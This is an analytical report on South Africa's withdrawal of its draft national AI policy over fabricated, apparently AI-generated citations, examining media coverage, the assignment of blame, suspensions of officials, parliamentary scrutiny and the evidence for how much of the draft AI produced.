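The most serious error was to report that AI wrote the policy, not just citations in it. The Next Web's headline was "South Africa used AI to write its AI policy". A blog reposted an article from the technology site Mashable under the title *South Africa withdraws its AI policy because it was AI-generated* (2026). UNN made the same claim in its headline and added in its text that AI had generated "some regulations", though the draft was not a regulation. *South Africa's Draft AI Policy Withdrawn Due to 'Fictitious' AI-Generated Citations*, on Slashdot, quotes the South African news site TimesLIVE as reporting that the policy "was compiled using AI". Slashdot's own headline attributed only the citations to AI.

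In April, nobody had established whether the department used AI to write the policy's text. The department had not said publicly, and Malatsi's statement dealt only with the citations.

The Next Web nonetheless attributed to Malatsi a much broader explanation than he had given, namely that officials had relied on generative AI for the drafting and then "published the output without verifying a single reference". The wording is very close to a passage in Tech Labari's earlier story, which said that the drafters had apparently "published the output without verifying a single citation" but did not attribute this claim to the minister.

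Officials may have used AI for some of the text, but these outlets had no evidence of it beyond the references. TechCentral was fair to write on the day of the withdrawal that the policy "may have been compiled using AI tools". The stronger claim was still appearing in September, when the summary line above Schutters' report in Daily Maverick joked about someone who "uses AI to draft a new national AI policy".

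### Similar cases and the claim that South Africa was first

Journalists soon compared the affair with earlier ones, many of them from the courts. The reposted Mashable article cites a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, which lists more than 900 legal cases involving AI hallucinations in the United States and four in South Africa. In TechCentral, Nkosinathi Ndlovu recalled two South African cases involving fabricated case law. After those cases, the Legal Practice Council began work in 2025 on rules for lawyers' use of AI.

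The Next Web cited an analysis in *Nature* which found that 2.6 per cent of scientific papers published in 2025 had at least one potentially hallucinated citation, up from 0.3 per cent in 2024. It estimated that this meant more than 110,000 of the year's seven million publications. The figures don't fit together well, because 2.6 per cent of seven million is 182,000.

Rest of World collected four cases that involved governments or public bodies:

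- **United States, May 2025.** The Trump administration's Make America Healthy Again report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, and the White House uploaded a corrected version within hours of calling the errors "formatting issues".
- **Australia, August 2025.** Academics alleged that a report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations contained fake references and invented quotes, and Deloitte later admitted errors caused by generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of its fee.
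- **Canada, November 2025.** Journalists found false citations in Deloitte's 526-page healthcare report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which now requires bidders for its contracts to disclose any planned use of AI.
- **European Union, 2025.** The cybersecurity agency ENISA admitted that two of its threat reports contained hallucinated sources, and German researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were incorrect.

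TechCentral reported that Deloitte refunded part of its fee in Australia. Rest of World put the refund at $290,000 out of $440,000, but the refund figure is doubtful. Deloitte charged about 440,000 Australian dollars, worth roughly 290,000 American dollars at the time, so the two numbers are probably the same sum in different currencies.

The American case most resembles the South African one in the officials' first response, because Malatsi's department also began by playing down its errors. The two Deloitte cases differ because outside consultants wrote those reports. Ndlovu still thought South Africa should learn from them, and wanted consultants who write policy for the state to disclose which AI tools they used and how they checked the results.

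ENISA's critics blamed its procedures more than the technology. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law and data ethics, wrote that the agency had no "mandatory verification step" and no clear rule on using AI. Ndlovu made the same complaint about South African departments.

In all four cases, the government or consultancy corrected the document or, as far as Rest of World reported, at least did not withdraw it. Rest of World concluded that South Africa was the first government to withdraw a document over AI hallucinations. iAfrica repeated this, adding the word "formally". It also repeated the doubtful report of a refund and misidentified Newfoundland's provincial government as Canada's, so its article does not independently support the claim that South Africa was first.

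Neither outlet described a search for earlier withdrawals, and nobody else appears to have published one. The claim covers any document from any government, possibly including a town council's report, and a single earlier example would disprove it. A narrower claim, that South Africa was the first country to withdraw a draft national policy for this reason, is also untested but more plausible, because governments publish few such policies and journalists watch them closely.

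## Who was held responsible

Foreign coverage of the affair was mainly about AI. In South Africa, the two largest parties in the coalition government, the African National Congress (ANC) and the Democratic Alliance (DA), also argued over who should be held responsible for the false references. The argument began before Malatsi, a DA politician, withdrew the draft.

### What the politicians argued

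Malatsi held that the officials who had drafted and checked the document must answer for it. He left the investigation to the director-general and promised consequences for those at fault. He gave the same assurance in a letter of 28 April to Khusela Diko, the ANC MP who chairs the portfolio committee (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*). Malatsi also apologised publicly, but MyBroadband reported that he would not say whether anyone would lose their job, because he did not want to influence the investigation.

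This approach limited the search for fault to officials. A director-general reports to the minister and cannot discipline him, so the inquiry was never likely to examine Malatsi's own role.

Diko wrote on X that he was looking for a scapegoat, or perhaps a "scape-bot", TechCentral reported on 26 April.

Two days later the ANC's study group, the party's MPs who deal with communications, made a longer case against him in the ANC Parliamentary Caucus' *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group called the episode one of the "most alarming failures of ministerial oversight" in the recent history of South Africa's digital governance. It mainly argued that people may leave drafting to a tool but remain responsible for judging what the tool produces. The group wanted Malatsi to appear before the committee as soon as possible and to tell Parliament which officials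 had drafted and checked the document. That last demand is in some tension with Diko's complaint about scapegoats, since it would have drawn public attention to the officials.

The study group also went beyond the evidence. The title of its statement refers to Malatsi's own use of AI in drafting the policy, but the group offered no evidence that he had used any. It claimed that internal investigations had confirmed that AI-generated citations passed unchecked through several layers of review. At that point, Malatsi had confirmed only that the sources were fictitious and had called AI the most plausible explanation. After the group issued its statement, he gave testimony that supports much of what it wrote about the failed reviews.

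Phumzile van Damme blamed both the department and the ministry for failing to check. She had been the DA's shadow minister of communications for more than five years, but had left the party on bad terms. TechCentral thought Malatsi's response implied that a junior official was at fault, a suggestion Van Damme rejected.

Dean Macpherson, the public works minister and a DA colleague of Malatsi's, called Diko's intervention "the very definition of grandstanding". Diko replied that DA ministers epitomised populism and would find governing harder than they had assumed.

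Macpherson had some grounds for suspecting party politics. The DA had joined the coalition in 2024 promising sharper governance than the ANC's, so the affair made it easy for the ANC to criticise the DA. MyBroadband also pointed out that President Cyril Ramaphosa and the ANC's other members of Cabinet had approved the draft, a fact the study group did not acknowledge. But Diko's motives do not affect whether Malatsi failed to check the document. Her main demand was also reasonable enough that he met it by Sunday evening.

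### The chain of approval

A draft policy passes through several hands before it reaches the Government Gazette, and those involved could have caught different things.

| Who | Part in this draft | What they could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Wrote the text and compiled the reference list | Any article that nobody had opened, and any undisclosed use of AI |
| Deputy director-general | Senior manager between the drafters and the director-general | Missing articles, by asking for copies or checking a sample |
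| Director-general | An acting director-general signed the foreword on 9 April | The lack of a checking step, by asking for a record of who had verified each source |
| Minister | Gave feedback on drafts and signed the Gazette notice on 9 April | The same gap, by asking for that record before signing |
| Cabinet | Approved the draft for comment on 25 March | Very little about single entries, though it could have required an assurance from the minister |

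The drafters had by far the best chance of catching the fabricated references, because only they could know, without looking anything up, whether anyone had read the listed articles. Checking the seven suspect entries would have taken them little more than half an hour.

A deputy director-general supervises a branch of a department and would not normally check a bibliography personally. Asking a drafter to send five of the listed journal articles would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, because seven of the 17 are suspect. If the five had been picked at random, the chance of missing all seven would have been about 4 per cent. No public account describes what checks, if any, were made at this level.

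Omega Shelembe signed the foreword as acting director-general. By the end of April, the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, was speaking for the department and running the inquiry. Shelembe's signature doesn't show that Jordan-Dyani approved the final text or that Shelembe read the reference list, and public accounts don't explain how the two divided the work on earlier versions. But anyone who signs a foreword is recommending the document to the public, and so has good reason to ask how the department checked it.

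Malatsi's signature mattered more politically. Daily Maverick argued that it remained on the Gazette notice regardless of who on the wider team was responsible for the checks. He could have asked whether somebody had looked up the articles on AI ethics, even if nobody could reasonably expect a minister to do it himself. His advisers, who had more time to read, could have asked too.

Cabinet was the least likely to notice. Ministers were deciding whether to invite public comment, and most of them would have relied on Malatsi and the officials who had already cleared the draft. The false entries were added after August 2024, but exactly when is unclear. If they were added in the two weeks between Cabinet's approval and Malatsi's signature, Cabinet never saw them. This seems unlikely, since a department should not change a text much once Cabinet has approved it, but only the version sent to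 Cabinet could show whether it happened.

The ANC's MPs also had a chance to notice the fabricated references, although they had no power to approve the draft. Before the withdrawal, their study group was at an advanced stage of planning its own public hearings on the draft. The group does not claim to have noticed the problem before News24 did.

### Two suspensions in each of two departments

On Thursday 30 April the department suspended two officials as a precaution. A precautionary suspension removes someone from duty during an investigation and implies no finding of guilt. In her statement, Jordan-Dyani said that "the irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the document's integrity and had led to an internal review. The department promised to communicate the outcome, according to Channel Africa's *Two SA officials suspended following withdrawal of AI draft policy*.

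TechCentral (2026) dated the announcement to the following weekend. This must be wrong, because BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026) is dated 30 April and Moyo's *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (2026) is dated 1 May.

TechCentral's headline, "Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle", could also mislead. The first two officials worked for the Department of Home Affairs, which had just suspended them over the false references in its immigration white paper. BusinessTech gave the total as four across Home Affairs and the communications department. Nobody has reported more than two suspensions over the AI policy.

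The Department of Home Affairs was more open about whom it had suspended than the communications department, which gave neither names nor ranks. Home Affairs announced that it had suspended a chief director, who ran the unit concerned, and a director involved in the drafting. It also hired an outside law firm to manage the disciplinary process. At the communications department, the director-general oversaw the inquiry, which was a weakness because it needed to establish, among other things, whether the department's leaders had set up adequate checks.

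The Sunday newspaper Rapport, citing anonymous government sources, named two officials as the focus of the investigation. They reportedly had until 29 April to explain the false references. MyBroadband, which relayed the story, could not establish whether they were the two suspended officials, and the department had not released any names by the end of May.

Rapport's sources described the two as experienced officials. If the sources were right about who was under investigation, van Damme's fear that a junior would take the blame was misplaced, although the wider complaint about scapegoats could still hold. Both officials had joined the department before Malatsi became minister in July 2024. This does little to excuse him, since the draft took shape under him and he had been minister for about 21 months when he signed the notice.

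Malatsi gave the first sign that he saw a problem beyond the conduct of two people when he presented his department's budget to MPs on 12 May. TechCentral quoted him as promising to "review our policy development process".

### The committee session of 26 May

The ANC's study group had demanded that Malatsi appear as soon as possible. In his letter to Diko, Malatsi had asked to appear once the investigation and a corrective plan were complete. The department said it had sent this letter before the study group published its demand. The session took place on 26 May, when the plan was ready but the investigation was unfinished.

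Parliament of South Africa (2026) had announced a briefing on the circumstances of the withdrawal, the way forward and consequence management. According to ITWeb, members complained that the department's "brief" presentation dealt with remedies and barely covered what had happened. They asked how Malatsi had chosen the expert panel, what it would cost, and why he preferred a small group to a colloquium with many participants. They also worried that the two suspended officials might become scapegoats for the department's lack of oversight.

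Malatsi could answer the question about cost because the panel members were unpaid. He had a harder time explaining how the false references had passed through drafting, review and approval.

Malatsi conceded that his department had learned of the problem from News24. No concerns about the references or about undeclared use of AI had emerged from its own processes. According to iAfrica, he called this "a massive oversight and a non-disclosure". When Shaik Subrathie, the whip of the ANC study group, asked about human oversight, Malatsi admitted a lapse "from my end", saying "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". He added that drafts sometimes carry a warning that references are unverified, but this one had none when it reached the ministry.

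This went further than his April statement, which mentioned only those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. But he still partly blamed the officials, because a ministry has less reason to check if it receives no warning.

Members pressed Malatsi on whether two people alone could explain what happened. He replied that an honest account would show "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", according to Moonstone. He told Adil Nchabeleng of the opposition MK Party that staff must disclose any use of AI, and that the department also needed internal safeguards in case they did not. Without those safeguards, he said, "we found ourselves vulnerable".

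He was right that disclosure is not enough, because someone who forgets to check a reference may also forget to mention the chatbot, or may want to hide it. But he described the missing safeguard as "AI authentication and verification systems", which sounds more complicated than necessary. The department could have caught these references by looking up the titles, without having to detect AI use.

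When members asked whether the government had the skills to lead policy on a subject that changes as fast as AI, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't." The department's AI policy lead had told Daily Maverick something similar in 2025, calling the policy's development "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough". A lack of expertise in AI may explain some of the draft's vague proposals, but it is a poor excuse for the reference list, which any careful official could have checked.

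Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document, and she traced the references to a translated document from Chile. When Diko pressed her, she would not confirm that the false entries themselves had come from there, because the investigation was still open. She also withheld details about the two officials, citing labour law and the need for a fair process.

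These were legitimate reasons for saying little about individuals, but she could still have described the stages of review and said which offices had signed off. The members' complaint was therefore fair, even though the ANC's own demand for an early appearance had made an incomplete answer more likely.

### The disciplinary process and the September account

At the session, Jordan-Dyani said the investigation was in its final stages. The department had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings, which would begin within weeks. It aimed to finish within 60 days and would then update the committee. She denied that the department was looking for scapegoats and said it did not want a "punitive process".

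Counting from the session, the 60 days ended on 25 July. More than four months later, in early December 2026, no outcome appears to be public. The hearings may have run late, or they may have ended without an announcement, since public bodies often keep disciplinary matters confidential. There is no public basis for saying that either official was guilty or that the department cleared them.

At the GovTech conference in September, Malatsi said the ministry had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft, Schutters reported. But he also admitted, as quoted in Whitehead's headline, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography."

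The two remarks are compatible, because a minister's office can argue at length about new regulators and incentives without reading the last eight pages. But the remarks weaken any defence that the ministry merely passed on a finished document. The ministry had read several versions closely enough to send comments, and could have asked about the sources each time. Malatsi's "we" could mean the ministry, the department or both. In May he had already acknowledged a lapse on his own side, so he probably meant to include himself.

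### Individual fault and the missing check

Whoever added the false entries to the list either failed to check them or knew they were false, which supports Malatsi's original position. But this does not show that the two suspended officials were responsible. They admitted to editing with ChatGPT, which is different from adding references, and the department has not published evidence linking either of them to a particular entry.

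The case against them also depends on what the department had required of its staff. Moonstone reports that the department did not regard using AI as misconduct, but objected to the lack of disclosure and the failure to verify sources. In May, however, it was still developing its internal framework for responsible AI use. Unless an earlier rule required disclosure, it would be hard to punish someone for not disclosing AI use. Failing to verify sources is a stronger charge, because checking references was part of the job long before ChatGPT.

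The evidence for a wider failure is stronger, since much of it comes from Malatsi himself. The false references stayed in the document through drafting, departmental review, consultation across government, the ministry and Cabinet. Apparently none of the reviewers had the task of looking up the sources, and each could assume that someone earlier had done it, so adding more approvals would not have helped.

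Calling this a "systems challenge" is somewhat evasive. A checking step exists only if somebody in authority creates it, and in a government department that is mainly the responsibility of the director-general and, politically, the minister. The lack of a check is therefore also a failure by particular people, even if they never saw the *AI Policy Journal* entry.

The evidence best supports Van Damme, who blamed both the department and the ministry. Diko was right that the minister shared responsibility, but the charge that he was looking for a scapegoat is harder to establish. It is supported by the fact that two unnamed officials are the only people known to have faced any formal consequence. But Malatsi told Parliament within a month that the failure went beyond individuals, which is not what someone would say if he wanted them to take all the blame.

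The unpublished findings could still change how blame is divided between the officials and the people who signed. The officials bear more of it if they assured their superiors that they had verified the references, and less if nobody asked them.

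## How much of the draft was written with AI

The case against the two suspended officials depends partly on what they used AI for. Public debate treated three claims as one: that an AI tool produced the false references, that officials used one to help with the text, and that AI wrote most of the policy. There is good circumstantial evidence for the first claim. The department has admitted that AI helped with some of the text but hasn't said how much. Nobody has published evidence that AI wrote most of the policy.

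Politicians and journalists often turned the claim that AI had probably produced the citations into a claim that it had been used to write the draft itself. EWN's *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible* reported that an internal investigation had established the use of AI tools "to draw up the draft policy". But in the statement EWN was quoting from, issued on 26 April, Malatsi said only that AI was the likely source of the citations. On 28 April, the ANC study group complained of policy documents outsourced to "tools known to hallucinate". In the budget debate on 12 May, the MP Malebo Kobe spoke of documents "carelessly stitched together by a chatbot".

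Parliament of South Africa (2026) was more careful when it announced the committee's May session, referring to allegations that "portions of the document" contained AI-generated content. The broader claim still appeared on 5 December, when the summary published with Moloto's (2026) article, *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, described officials who "used hallucinating AI to draft policy".

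### What officials admitted

In April, the department did not answer News24's question about AI use, but officials said more over the next month. Two especially useful reports on this change are Molefe's *Malatsi admits irresponsible AI use in policy drafting, vows tighter oversight* (2026), which covers the budget debate, and TechAfrica News' *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal* (2026), which has the fullest quotation from the committee session.

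| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Part of the draft | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | The department | It is reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies" | References, with no answer about AI | News24 |
| 26 April | Malatsi | Unchecked AI-generated citations are the "most plausible explanation" | References | Moonstone |
| 30 April | Jordan-Dyani | "Irresponsible use of AI tools" compromised the document | Not specified | ITWeb |
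| 12 May | Malatsi | Somebody used generative AI irresponsibly during drafting | Not specified | Molefe |
| 26 May | Malatsi | Nobody disclosed the use of AI "in the formulation of the policy" | The policy, and "most importantly" the references | TechAfrica News |
| 26 May | Jordan-Dyani | The suspended officials acknowledged editing with ChatGPT | The document | Moonstone |

*Virtue of necessity* (Creamer, 2026) quotes Malatsi telling MPs in late May that generative AI had been "used irresponsibly during the drafting process". Malatsi had already conceded this on 12 May, according to Molefe.

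The phrase could refer only to compiling the bibliography, which is also part of drafting, although it sounds like an admission that AI wrote policy text. Reuters took the narrower reading and reported that he had acknowledged a lack of disclosure about AI use in compiling the references. His words in TechAfrica News cover both the policy and its references, and are the closest the government has come to confirming that somebody used AI for the reference list. But he spoke before the investigation had finished and did not present this as one of its findings.

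The ANC's Shaik Subrathie asked Malatsi whether officials had used AI at any stage. According to ITWeb, Malatsi replied that nothing in the substance had raised "any red flags about any undeclared use of AI", and that the drafts reaching the ministry gave no sign of it. His reply describes what the ministry knew before News24's report. It is weak evidence of how officials wrote the text, because the same reviewers had also missed the fabricated references.

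ChatGPT is the only tool officials have named. The published accounts of the session don't include the version, date or prompt, or identify the passages the two officials edited. The department has not named any drafter, although Rapport identified two people as the focus of the investigation. Jordan-Dyani was relaying what the two officials had told the department, so the public does not have their own words or a record of what they did.

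"Editing" could mean anything from correcting commas to turning rough notes into a chapter. It could also explain the fabricated references, since ChatGPT might have added them if an official pasted in a long document and asked for a better version. Jordan-Dyani did not suggest that this happened, and she treated the origin of the references as a separate matter.

### Other explanations for the references

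The volume numbers in the seven suspect entries make it less likely that a person invented them. The entries cite six real journals, and for four of these the volume number fits the year. To get this right, a person would have needed to look up each journal, and would then have had real articles to cite instead. A person could still have invented the entries to make the list look better researched, and no editor's denial can rule that out.

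A language model could get a journal's volume number right much more easily than an article's page numbers. The volume number normally rises by one each year, and every citation of the journal in the training text repeats the pattern. Page numbers follow no such pattern, and that is where the errors in entries 10, 22 and 33 are. A person who knew the journals but guessed the pages could have made the same errors, so they don't prove that a language model wrote the entries.

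Careless copying explains other faults in the list, such as the misspelling of Stuart Russell's name, but it doesn't explain these references. A miscopied reference normally keeps enough detail for a reader to find the work. The reference to Karr and Smith matches no article in the cited issue, and nobody has found its title elsewhere. A careless copyist would also have had to garble the reference to every journal article about AI in Africa while leaving the other ten recognisable.

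Another possible explanation is the translated Chilean document that Jordan-Dyani mentioned to the committee. Moonstone quotes her as calling it "the source at which the information emanates in terms of those references", but she would not confirm that the false entries came from it.

This explanation is hard to believe if it means simple copying. A Chilean document is unlikely to cite seven articles on African AI policy and ethics, especially articles that don't exist.

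The explanation could still be true. An official might have asked ChatGPT to translate the document and adapt it to South Africa, and the model might have replaced Chilean sources with South African ones that sounded suitable. Or the document might have been a comparison of several countries, written by someone who had already used AI. Both are guesses, and in both a language model would still have produced the references. Even if the officials copied the entries unchanged, a person or a program must have invented them earlier.

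The department could test its explanation by publishing the original document and the translation. If the seven entries are in the Spanish text, the officials copied somebody else's mistake. If they appear only in the English version, the translation or a later stage introduced them.

The department's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*, from 2024, contains none of the seven titles. Nobody has published a search of the 28 submissions listed in the draft, and one of them could contain the titles. Companies and consultants use chatbots too, so a submission is a more plausible source of false references about South Africa than a Chilean document.

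### What the measured error rates imply

Studies of citation errors help show whether a model could plausibly have got all seven references wrong. In the biomedical study by Topaz and colleagues, more than half of the responses cited works the researchers could not find.

If each of the seven references had an independent 50 per cent chance of being false, all seven would be false less than 1 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance for each, that rises to about 48 per cent. Mistakes within one chatbot reply are not really independent, and the evidence that entry 19 is false is weaker than for the others. Still, if a model compiled these entries, it probably did much worse than the models in the biomedical study did on average.

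That would be expected for this subject, since models recall little-cited papers poorly. Adams says training data represents Africa as a whole poorly, so a model asked for African policy research is more likely to "fill in the gaps" with sources that do not exist.

Error rates measure how often models invent references when asked for them, but the chance that an invented reference came from a model also depends on how often people invent them. Academics and officials have occasionally done so. But it would be unusual for a person to make up seven complete and plausible references to imaginary articles, all on the subject of the document, while chatbots commonly produce such references. Given the admitted use of ChatGPT as well, AI very likely produced the false references, however they got into the draft.

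A model with a search tool can copy real records, which should reduce invention. None of the seven fabricated entries has a link or a DOI, which might suggest that the model worked from memory. But four other entries have the same unusual quotation marks, and these include commentary on the framework of August 2024. A model trained before that date could have known about the commentary only if it searched for it or a user supplied it. If all eleven entries came from one exchange, the model may therefore have had access to current material and still invented seven articles. Alternatively, an official may have combined references from several places.

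### Why the text does not reveal its author

Some of the draft reads like a chatbot's writing. The conclusion calls the policy "a strategic blueprint" and describes an approach that "not only fosters trust among citizens and stakeholders but also mitigates potential risks". A suspicious reader might take this as evidence that ChatGPT wrote the passage in 2026.

Most of the draft is older text. Eight of the eleven sentences in the conclusion printed in the Government Gazette (2026) come from the conclusion of the 2024 framework, with small changes such as "policy" for "framework". The section on using AI in government also reuses the framework's instructions, including one to "develop guidelines for ethical and effective AI deployment in government operations". Both documents call the policy the "foundational basis" for later AI rules.

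This reuse counts against the claim that AI generated the draft from scratch in 2026. But people may have used AI to write the reused passages, because ChatGPT had been available for about 21 months when the department published the framework. A person typed at least some of the framework, since it contains errors that chatbots rarely make. One heading refers to a "Human Cantered Approach", and another passage is about overcoming "poverty, unemployment and equality".

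Several people appear to have written the later additions. Two consecutive pages of the draft mix American spellings such as "utilize" and "democratizing" with British ones such as "incentivise" and "personalised". This mix would be natural if officials had assembled the text from their own writing, submissions and earlier documents, but also if they had added a few paragraphs from ChatGPT, so the spelling cannot show which happened.

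Detection software can also misjudge how much of the draft was written with AI. A typical detector estimates how closely a passage resembles text that language models produce. Policy documents, like much chatbot prose, are formal, repetitive and full of stock phrases, so a detector can flag a passage that a careful official wrote without AI. An official can also lower the score of chatbot text by rewording it.

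A detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of pages written by people would flag about four of the 78 pages before the reference list, even if officials had written them all without any help. If it correctly flagged a page, it still could not distinguish a paragraph that ChatGPT had written from one that an official had written and ChatGPT had polished. That distinction matters here because the officials admitted to using ChatGPT for editing.

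Direct traces of AI use are much better evidence than writing style. Rest of World, citing The Washington Post, reports that some web addresses in the references of the American report on children's health contained a code that people often take as a marker of ChatGPT. The links in the South African reference list contain no such code. This does little to show that the seven suspect entries were written without AI, since they have no links, and a person can delete the code in seconds.

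An admission can also help, as Deloitte's did in the Australian case. The South African officials have made one too, but it is too vague to show how much of the text they changed.

### Records that could settle the question

The department probably has better evidence in its own files. Successive versions of the draft would show when the seven entries appeared, and a file history could show whose account added them. If all eleven entries with quotation marks appeared at once, that would suggest a single source. If whole pages of text appeared at once, that would suggest somebody had pasted them, although the file alone might not show where they came from.

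A ChatGPT log containing the title of the Karr and Smith article would connect the tool to that reference, and the prompt would show whether the official had asked for sources, a translation or a rewrite. The logs might no longer exist, especially if the officials used personal accounts, so an empty chat history would prove very little.

The investigation's report should bring this material together, but it is not public. In the meantime, the department could release its version history and the Chilean document without naming anyone. Labour law may justify withholding the officials' names, but it is a weaker reason for withholding which pages they edited.

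### Proposals for disclosure and checking

Nomalanga Mashinini, a cyber-law lecturer, argued that the affair should be understood as a failure of verification and oversight, not as an embarrassment. In her view, readers could not retrace the research behind the policy and could no longer assume that information from the government was reliable. The African Mirror and Stuff both republished her article, which Stuff says first appeared in The Conversation, a site for articles by academics.

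Mashinini wanted the department itself to meet three principles of responsible AI before it revised the policy. Accountability required it to explain fully how far the false sources had affected the policy. Transparency required it to name the tool, the person and the stage of drafting, and to disclose whether AI had produced the literature review, the founding values or the synthesis of public comments. Explainability required a review of each section, so that readers could trace what had shaped it.

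The public learned from the May session the name of one tool and that two unnamed officials used it for editing. It still does not know which sections they edited, or whether AI summarised the public submissions. The last question deserves more attention than it has received, because an inaccurate summary could have changed what officials believed the public wanted, and a check of the bibliography would not reveal the error.

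Reviewing which sections relied on the false sources would be less useful than Mashinini expected, because the draft's footnotes do not cite those sources. It would be more useful to record where officials used AI in the text and who checked the result.

Mashinini also wanted the revised policy to make a specific body responsible for synthetic media, such as deepfakes, and for the integrity of public information. Regulators already have overlapping powers in this area, and Mashinini thought the country needed agreed definitions and remedies rather than new institutions. This may be a good idea, but it would not have stopped the department from publishing the fabricated references.

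Mashinini's article ends with a three-sentence disclosure, which says that he used the AI system Claude to improve the readability of a finished draft and takes full responsibility for the contents. The suspended officials described the same kind of use, and the example shows that a disclosure can be brief. Editing with AI need not compromise a document if its author wrote the substance and checked the sources.

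Adams similarly considers it naive to expect governments to avoid AI, and proposes departmental rules requiring officials to disclose their use of AI, verify all its output and remain accountable for it. Khusela Diko quipped that the department should produce its next draft "without using ChatGPT this time", as TechCentral reported. A ban would be simpler to state but hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished paragraph whether an official used AI.

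The department decided to regulate the use of AI rather than ban it. Jordan-Dyani told MPs that it would set requirements for disclosure, validation and accountability, and was working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance for other institutions. The Citizen (2026) reported that Malatsi had assigned the expert panel to authenticate every reference in the withdrawn draft.

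Rendani Mbuvha, a statistician at Wits University, expected more such blunders as governments adopt AI and wanted policymakers to learn about AI's shortcomings, according to The Citizen's *AI hallucination forces policy withdrawal, but expert frames it as governance lesson*. Training would help officials recognise the risk, but they would still need to open the cited sources.

If the "authentication" systems that Malatsi wants include software that detects AI-written text, they will have the limits described above. Requiring drafters to attach a copy of every work they cite would be more reliable. It would catch a false reference whether it came from ChatGPT, a Chilean document or an official who made it up.
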